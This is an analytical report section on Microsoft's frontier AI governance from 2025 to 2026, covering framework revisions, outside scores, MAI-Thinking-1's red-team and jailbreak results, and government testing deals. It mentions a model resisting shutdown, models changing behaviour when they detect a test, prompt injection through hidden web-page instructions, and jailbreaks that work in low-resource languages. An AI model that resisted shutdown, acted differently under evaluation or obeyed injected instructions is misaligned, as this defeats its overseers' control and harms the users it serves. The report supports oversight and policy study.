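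The second test is awkward to apply to autonomy. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons gives users less dangerous information, so its weapons rating can fall. But the autonomy table rates what the model can do, and customers would be paying for its ability to work for days without help. Microsoft could require human approval for important actions, block work on AI research, or limit access to trusted customers. These controls would make the model safer without making it less capable, and Microsoft does not explain whether they are enough to lower a high rating to medium. Its assessors may take product safeguards into account, so they could argue that the controls are enough, but a strict reading of the table would keep the same model off the market.

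### What Microsoft left to its own judgment

The example depends on words such as "range" and "complex", and the weapons and cyber thresholds depend on "meaningful uplift". Microsoft attached no test scores to these terms. It argued that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the science of measuring such risks is still young. That is a fair reason, since a poor numerical threshold could create false confidence. But without scores, two careful assessors could rate the same model differently, and the difference between high and medium determines whether Microsoft may release it.

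The executives' power to delegate adds to the problem, because Microsoft names no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require the delegate to be independent of the team that built the model. The company provides for internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting by employees, but none of these gives an outsider a say in the decision. The executives or their delegates also decide whether to accept the case that a risk is under control, so the pause clause depends on their willingness to use it.

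Crampton has a small formal role. As Chief Responsible AI Officer, she must review any update to the company's practices under the framework before Microsoft adopts it. This step is worded as a review rather than an approval, and she has no explicit veto. Her office also has no separate vote on releasing a model, although she could take part in that decision as one of the responsible executives or as a delegate.

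### How outsiders scored it

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 weighted criteria came from established practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases such as "we may consider", and counted four groups of criteria equally:

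| Group | Microsoft | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 24% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

The detailed tables in the appendix give Microsoft slightly higher totals, 19 percent overall and 27 percent for governance. Its score for identifying risks tied with Cohere's and Naver's for the lowest. Stelling and colleagues found no sign of risk modeling, the step-by-step analysis of how a capability could lead to harm, and no explanation of why Microsoft had chosen its three capabilities. They also called the threshold for a pause vague.

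Microsoft did much better on some individual criteria. It received 90 percent for describing its governance structure, the best mark of the twelve. It received 75 percent each for how often it evaluates models, for naming who is responsible for risk decisions, and for protecting employees who raise concerns.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure what a company wrote down. The standard was also deliberately high. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score a little over 50 percent. Microsoft's 18 percent is therefore weak evidence about how safe its models are, but it shows that the company had written down little that an outsider could hold it to.

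Stelling and colleagues assessed the February 2025 text. When they updated their paper in March 2026, they still credited Microsoft with a promise to review the framework every six months, although the company had revised the framework and dropped that promise in February 2026.

### What changed in February 2026

The 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the four ratings, the thresholds for the original three capabilities, the executive decision and the pause clause. Most of the other important rules changed:

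| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberoperations, autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models that need screening | Those Microsoft optimizes for, or expects to have, frontier capabilities; any above 10^26 FLOPs | Those that frontier-model laws cover, such as the laws of the EU, California and New York |
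| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screening if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute |
| Repeat of the screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a released model's risks |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions |
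| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | In ways suited to the model's risks, with experts independent of its developers deciding when to involve them |

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as the ability to distort people's behavior or beliefs strategically and at scale. The company is still researching how to test models for both before release and how much risk to accept, and it has not set low, medium, high or critical thresholds for either. If a model resisted being shut down during a test, staff would have no scale for rating the risk and no fixed point at which they had to act. The pause clause could still apply, because it covers any risk Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce, but executives would have no threshold for deciding when to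 use it.

Other companies have the same difficulty. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the twelve companies' plans for treating risks, with a median score of 6 percent.

The fine-tuning rule is easier to apply. If a base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, Microsoft must screen its modified version once the fine-tuning exceeds 10^25 FLOPs, a third of that amount. When another company has not disclosed its model's training compute, Microsoft uses a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs (a third of 10^25). Both thresholds are high, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training.

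Microsoft also fixed some of the weaknesses that had lowered its score. It now describes risk models for each tracked capability, covering likely attackers, scenarios and technical obstacles. It also looks for new dangers through open-ended red teaming, literature reviews and incident monitoring. Under the same scoring criteria, these additions would probably raise its marks for identifying risks, but the longer gaps between reviews could lower other marks.

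Two smaller edits do not appear by name in the change log. Microsoft removed its definition of "frontier capabilities", although that phrase still determines which models receive a deeper assessment. The removal could extend that assessment to models that only match their rivals, or it could leave more to the assessors' judgment. The company also deleted a reference to automated monitoring of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This deletion is odd because the same revision added loss of control, and a monitor might notice an attempt to deceive in the written reasoning.

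### Did the policy change?

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" but provide greater transparency. Crampton signed the report's foreword, but it does not mention the framework, so this statement is the company's rather than hers. The framework did require her to review the revision before Microsoft adopted it.

The statement is plausible for some of the new text, because Microsoft may have modeled risks and used outside testers before it described these practices publicly. Microsoft reported that over the previous year it had worked with eight firms and government institutes that had expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

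It is not convincing for the schedule or the scope. In 2025 the company promised to repeat deeper assessments at least every six months, and in 2026 it promised to do so only after a material change. Microsoft's change log lists both this change and the new scope. Perhaps "operational policy" means what staff do day to day. They may still run the assessments twice a year, or no model may have reached that stage, in which case dropping the schedule had no immediate effect. Even then, Microsoft has weakened a public commitment, and outsiders can hold it only to its public commitments.

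### The effect of following the law

Microsoft linked the revision to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to the new laws in California and New York. This strengthens the framework in an important way, because the company can no longer exempt a model by deciding that it is not a frontier model. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though they note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The 30-day deadline for publishing revisions is also firmer than the original "where appropriate".

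Aligning the framework with the law arguably loosens it, starting with the models that no law covers. Under the 2025 text, Microsoft had to screen any model that it expected might have frontier capabilities. The revision removed that trigger, so a capable model outside the legal definitions now needs screening only if the fine-tuning rule applies. If lawmakers narrow those definitions, the framework will cover fewer models. The risk of fines for breaking promises can also give a company a reason to make fewer of them.

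Microsoft could have avoided most of this by keeping its own trigger alongside the legal ones, since a duty to review the framework once a year does not prevent more frequent reviews. The law also does not explain why Microsoft ended its deeper six-monthly assessments, a change it attributed to "emerging industry standards" in the change log. On balance, the revision makes the framework easier to enforce for the models it clearly covers but reduces what Microsoft promises beyond the legal minimum.

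Both versions mostly exclude models that Microsoft buys or resells. In the 2026 appendix, Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning models it develops itself. The fine-tuning rule extends the framework to another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it heavily. An OpenAI model sold on Azure without such retraining falls under Microsoft's broader responsible AI rules rather than the framework's ratings and pause clause.

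## The rewritten Responsible AI Standard and Microsoft's own models in 2026

Microsoft's broader rules, which cover its use of OpenAI's models, also changed in 2026. In its annual transparency report, published on 2 September, the company described a "re-engineered" Responsible AI Standard (Mitchell, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, 2026). Microsoft had needed to supplement the 2022 version with requirements for generative AI in 2023, then with guidance in 2024 and 2025 on newer features such as long-term memory and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the redesign, and the company tested it against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

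### How the new Standard works

The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for individual customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own websites and products.

The Developer Chapter has separate rules for models, for platform services that customers use to build their own AI software, and for finished applications. Each category has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology by finding out whether any of its abilities or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and sensitive conversations. For frontier models, these requirements set the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework.

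Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account, is an application with agentic abilities, so both the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents are relevant. It also went through a Sensitive Use review, where one of the reviewers' concerns was that someone could hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a web page. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instruction already gave permission. A broadly worded request might therefore remove the check.

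Under the Deployer Chapter, a team studies the original developer's documentation, assesses how its own use could go wrong, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. Staff must be able to override or stop the system. Deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". This is stricter than the 2022 rule, under which teams had to follow whatever requirements applied to a Restricted Use.

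In her foreword to the transparency report, Crampton argued that the six principles had lasted through several generations of AI but that the rules beneath them had to change faster. She wrote that the new design lets Microsoft respond "more nimbly" to new capabilities, uses and governance questions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives a more technical reason. Agents combine models, tools, data and people, so testing one model or application on its own can miss risks that arise when these parts interact.

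Both reasons are sound, but they also make it easy for staff to loosen the rules quickly. Outsiders could follow such changes only if Microsoft published the requirements. Microsoft released the whole Standard in 2022, but its 2026 transparency report only summarizes the rewritten version. The summary is too general to show whether a team that misses its release criteria can still agree on a plan with reviewers and continue.

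### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalization across sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent a system from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. In its consumer products, Microsoft uses standing instructions to the model, content filters, prepared responses to talk of suicide or self-harm, age limits and parental controls.

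The Bing chatbot that told Kevin Roose it loved him in 2023 is an example of what the policy aims to prevent. Microsoft responded then by limiting the length of chats. The new policy addresses the behavior itself, but compliance will be hard to check. Microsoft is still working with MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI tests, on how to measure psychological and social risks. The company also offers memory and personalization as useful features, so its teams have to limit the attachment these features can encourage.

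### What the review figures show

From July 2025 to June 2026, product teams submitted more than 450 cases for Sensitive Use review and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a separate check before release. More than 30 percent of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for customers, and about a fifth of those custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences.

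The total since 2019 passed 1,900, up from roughly 600 in May 2023, when Microsoft was completing about 13.5 reviews a month. The latest figure works out to more than 37 a month, nearly three times as many. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures are for completed reviews and the new ones are for submissions, but Crampton's office clearly handles far more work than it did.

The counts don't show how strict the reviews are. Microsoft sorted the Sensitive Use cases by type of technology and customer, but did not say how many it refused, delayed or sent back for changes. Even a refusal count would be incomplete, because a team may drop a bad idea before anyone formally rejects it. But Microsoft could publish outcomes, as it did for the more than 600 AI safety and security cases its security center opened in 2025, 28 percent of which turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

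Its case studies partly fill the gap. Copilot Health answers questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. Before releasing it, the team worked with Crampton's office and identified two main risks, that answers would lack credible sources and that they would lack important context. The product now draws on vetted health sources and asks follow-up questions. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it only to selected adults in the United States. Reviews can evidently shape a product, but Microsoft chose the examples, and they describe products it released.

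In the 2,500 generative AI checks, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns the requirements based on their answers. This saves time on simple launches, but a wrong answer can result in requirements that are too light for a risky product. Microsoft says it added quality controls to catch such mistakes but gave no error rate.

### MAI-Thinking-1

For years Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The deal also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, according to Fortune (2025). Those limits ended in late 2025, and in November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI unit, announced a "superintelligence" team to build more advanced models.

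This matters because the Frontier Governance Framework mainly governs models that Microsoft develops itself. Microsoft could test OpenAI's finished models, add filters or decline to sell them, but OpenAI controlled the training. For its own models, Microsoft is responsible for choosing the data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and deciding what to test before release.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the most useful example so far. It is a general-purpose reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering. Microsoft gave selected customers access in June 2026 and opened a public preview on 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Human raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49 to 45 percent, but preferred the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 to it.

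The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), contains enough detail to estimate the training compute. The model uses about 35 billion parameters at a time, and it learned from 33.55 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3.355 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards. It is about one-fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2025 framework. The 2026 version instead uses legal definitions of a frontier model, which MAI-Thinking-1 may not meet.

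Microsoft AI tested the model's safety in 15 rounds of internal red teaming, which covered more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten conversational turns each. Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested it separately, which fits the company's 2023 promise to arrange outside testing for highly capable models it trained. They found that in six languages, including Yoruba and Khmer, the model would give answers it reliably refused to give in English. More training closed much of that gap.

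The unit also ran about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's answers | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

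These results put MAI-Thinking-1 level with its competitors, whose scores also benefited from their providers' safety filters. But the results measure whether the model refuses, while the Frontier Governance Framework is about what a model can do. Tests of dangerous capabilities, including how much a model would help someone build a weapon, were "out of scope for this release". More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded, so it would be useful to know what a successful attacker could get. The jailbreak prompts covered many kinds of harm, so that rate is not specific to weapons.

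Microsoft gives no reason in the technical report for leaving the tests out. It could argue, perhaps rightly, that a medium-sized model adds little danger when stronger ones are already on sale. The internal red team also did not test the model's use of tools, although Microsoft AI promotes the model for coding work that depends on them and the company's transparency report lists "agentic risks" among its main concerns. Microsoft did further testing between the private and public previews, which may have covered some of these gaps.

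Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the short document meant to inform customers, adds almost nothing and refers readers to the technical report for safety. The fields for acceptable use policy, supported languages and public data summary contain the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. Microsoft AI did publish a separate *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, which describes the use of safety filters on the training data.

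### Testing by governments

Government institutes specialize in the kind of testing missing from that report. On 5 May 2026, four weeks before the technical report's date, Microsoft announced agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions let testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Google DeepMind and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI.

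IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Crampton's argument that well-made tests show whether systems work as intended and help the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. Microsoft added in its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), that it could not do all of this alone, because governments have national security expertise that companies lack. The British agreement also includes research on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations, the subject of the Sensitive Interactions Policy.

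The argument about expertise is strong, because a company can't easily judge whether its model helps with a weapon if the relevant knowledge is secret. Microsoft compared the work to testing airbags and brakes. But a car that fails a mandatory safety test can't go on sale, while Microsoft's announcement mentions no government power to stop a release and no duty to publish the results. The licensing agency Microsoft proposed in 2023 would have had much more control. Testing also has technical limits, since Microsoft's own researchers found that reasoning models change their behavior when they detect a test.

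The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 credits the model's independent testing to Microsoft's red team and vendors, and does not mention either institute. The agreements were only a month old, so later models will better show how Microsoft uses them.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September, Suleyman's unit published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment. The 37-page document will guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft sets principles for how models should behave and bans certain actions (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

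The word "humanist" comes from Suleyman's idea of "humanist superintelligence". In an earlier essay for Microsoft AI, he described very capable systems that serve people, focus on particular problems and work within limits, rather than an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

The Standard sets rules for how employees build, test and release AI, while the code describes how the finished model should act. The code is also narrower because it covers Microsoft AI's own models but not the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. The two overlap where the Standard regulates model behavior directly, as the Sensitive Interactions Policy does.

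They could also conflict. When it launched MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI wrote that its models must not refuse legitimate requests "under the guise of safety and compliance", and it trained the model to treat needless refusals as a defect. The transparency report, published 12 days before the draft code, describes no procedure for settling a dispute in which Crampton's office wants a model to refuse a category of requests that Suleyman's unit considers legitimate. The Standard applies across the company, so the code should not exempt a model from review. A serious disagreement would presumably go to the Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and Kevin Scott. For the severe risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, the responsible executives would decide.

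### Regulation and the calls to slow down

Microsoft took a cautious position on regulation in its September transparency report. It warned that overly broad or prescriptive rules could slow innovation and that gaps in the rules could undermine trust. It favored "practical and interoperable" approaches, meaning rules that work together across countries. In July it had signed an EU code on labeling AI-generated content. The report's section on regulation does not repeat the 2023 licensing proposal. Smith was still calling for common safety standards in 2026, so the company has not turned against regulation, but common standards are a much less specific request than a licensing agency.

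In July 2026, Crampton also commented on how countries gain access to AI. She told Euronews that "AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone", referring to a country's control over the AI it depends on. Her view suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services to governments, though few countries could build everything themselves.

Tilo noted in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (2026) that the draft code came out amid calls from within the industry to slow AI development. Suleyman responded to such calls in Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), saying that "now's the time" for the top laboratories to work together on safety, and that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Disclosure alone would not slow development, since a company could report its progress and continue at full speed. But it would make a joint slowdown easier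 to agree on and check, because each laboratory would have some evidence of what the others were doing.

Suleyman was speaking as head of the unit that builds Microsoft's models. In her September foreword, Crampton describes AI as advancing "at extraordinary speed" and argues for governance that can keep up. She does not discuss slowing development, but she wrote the foreword before Suleyman's interview, so the omission is weak evidence of her view.
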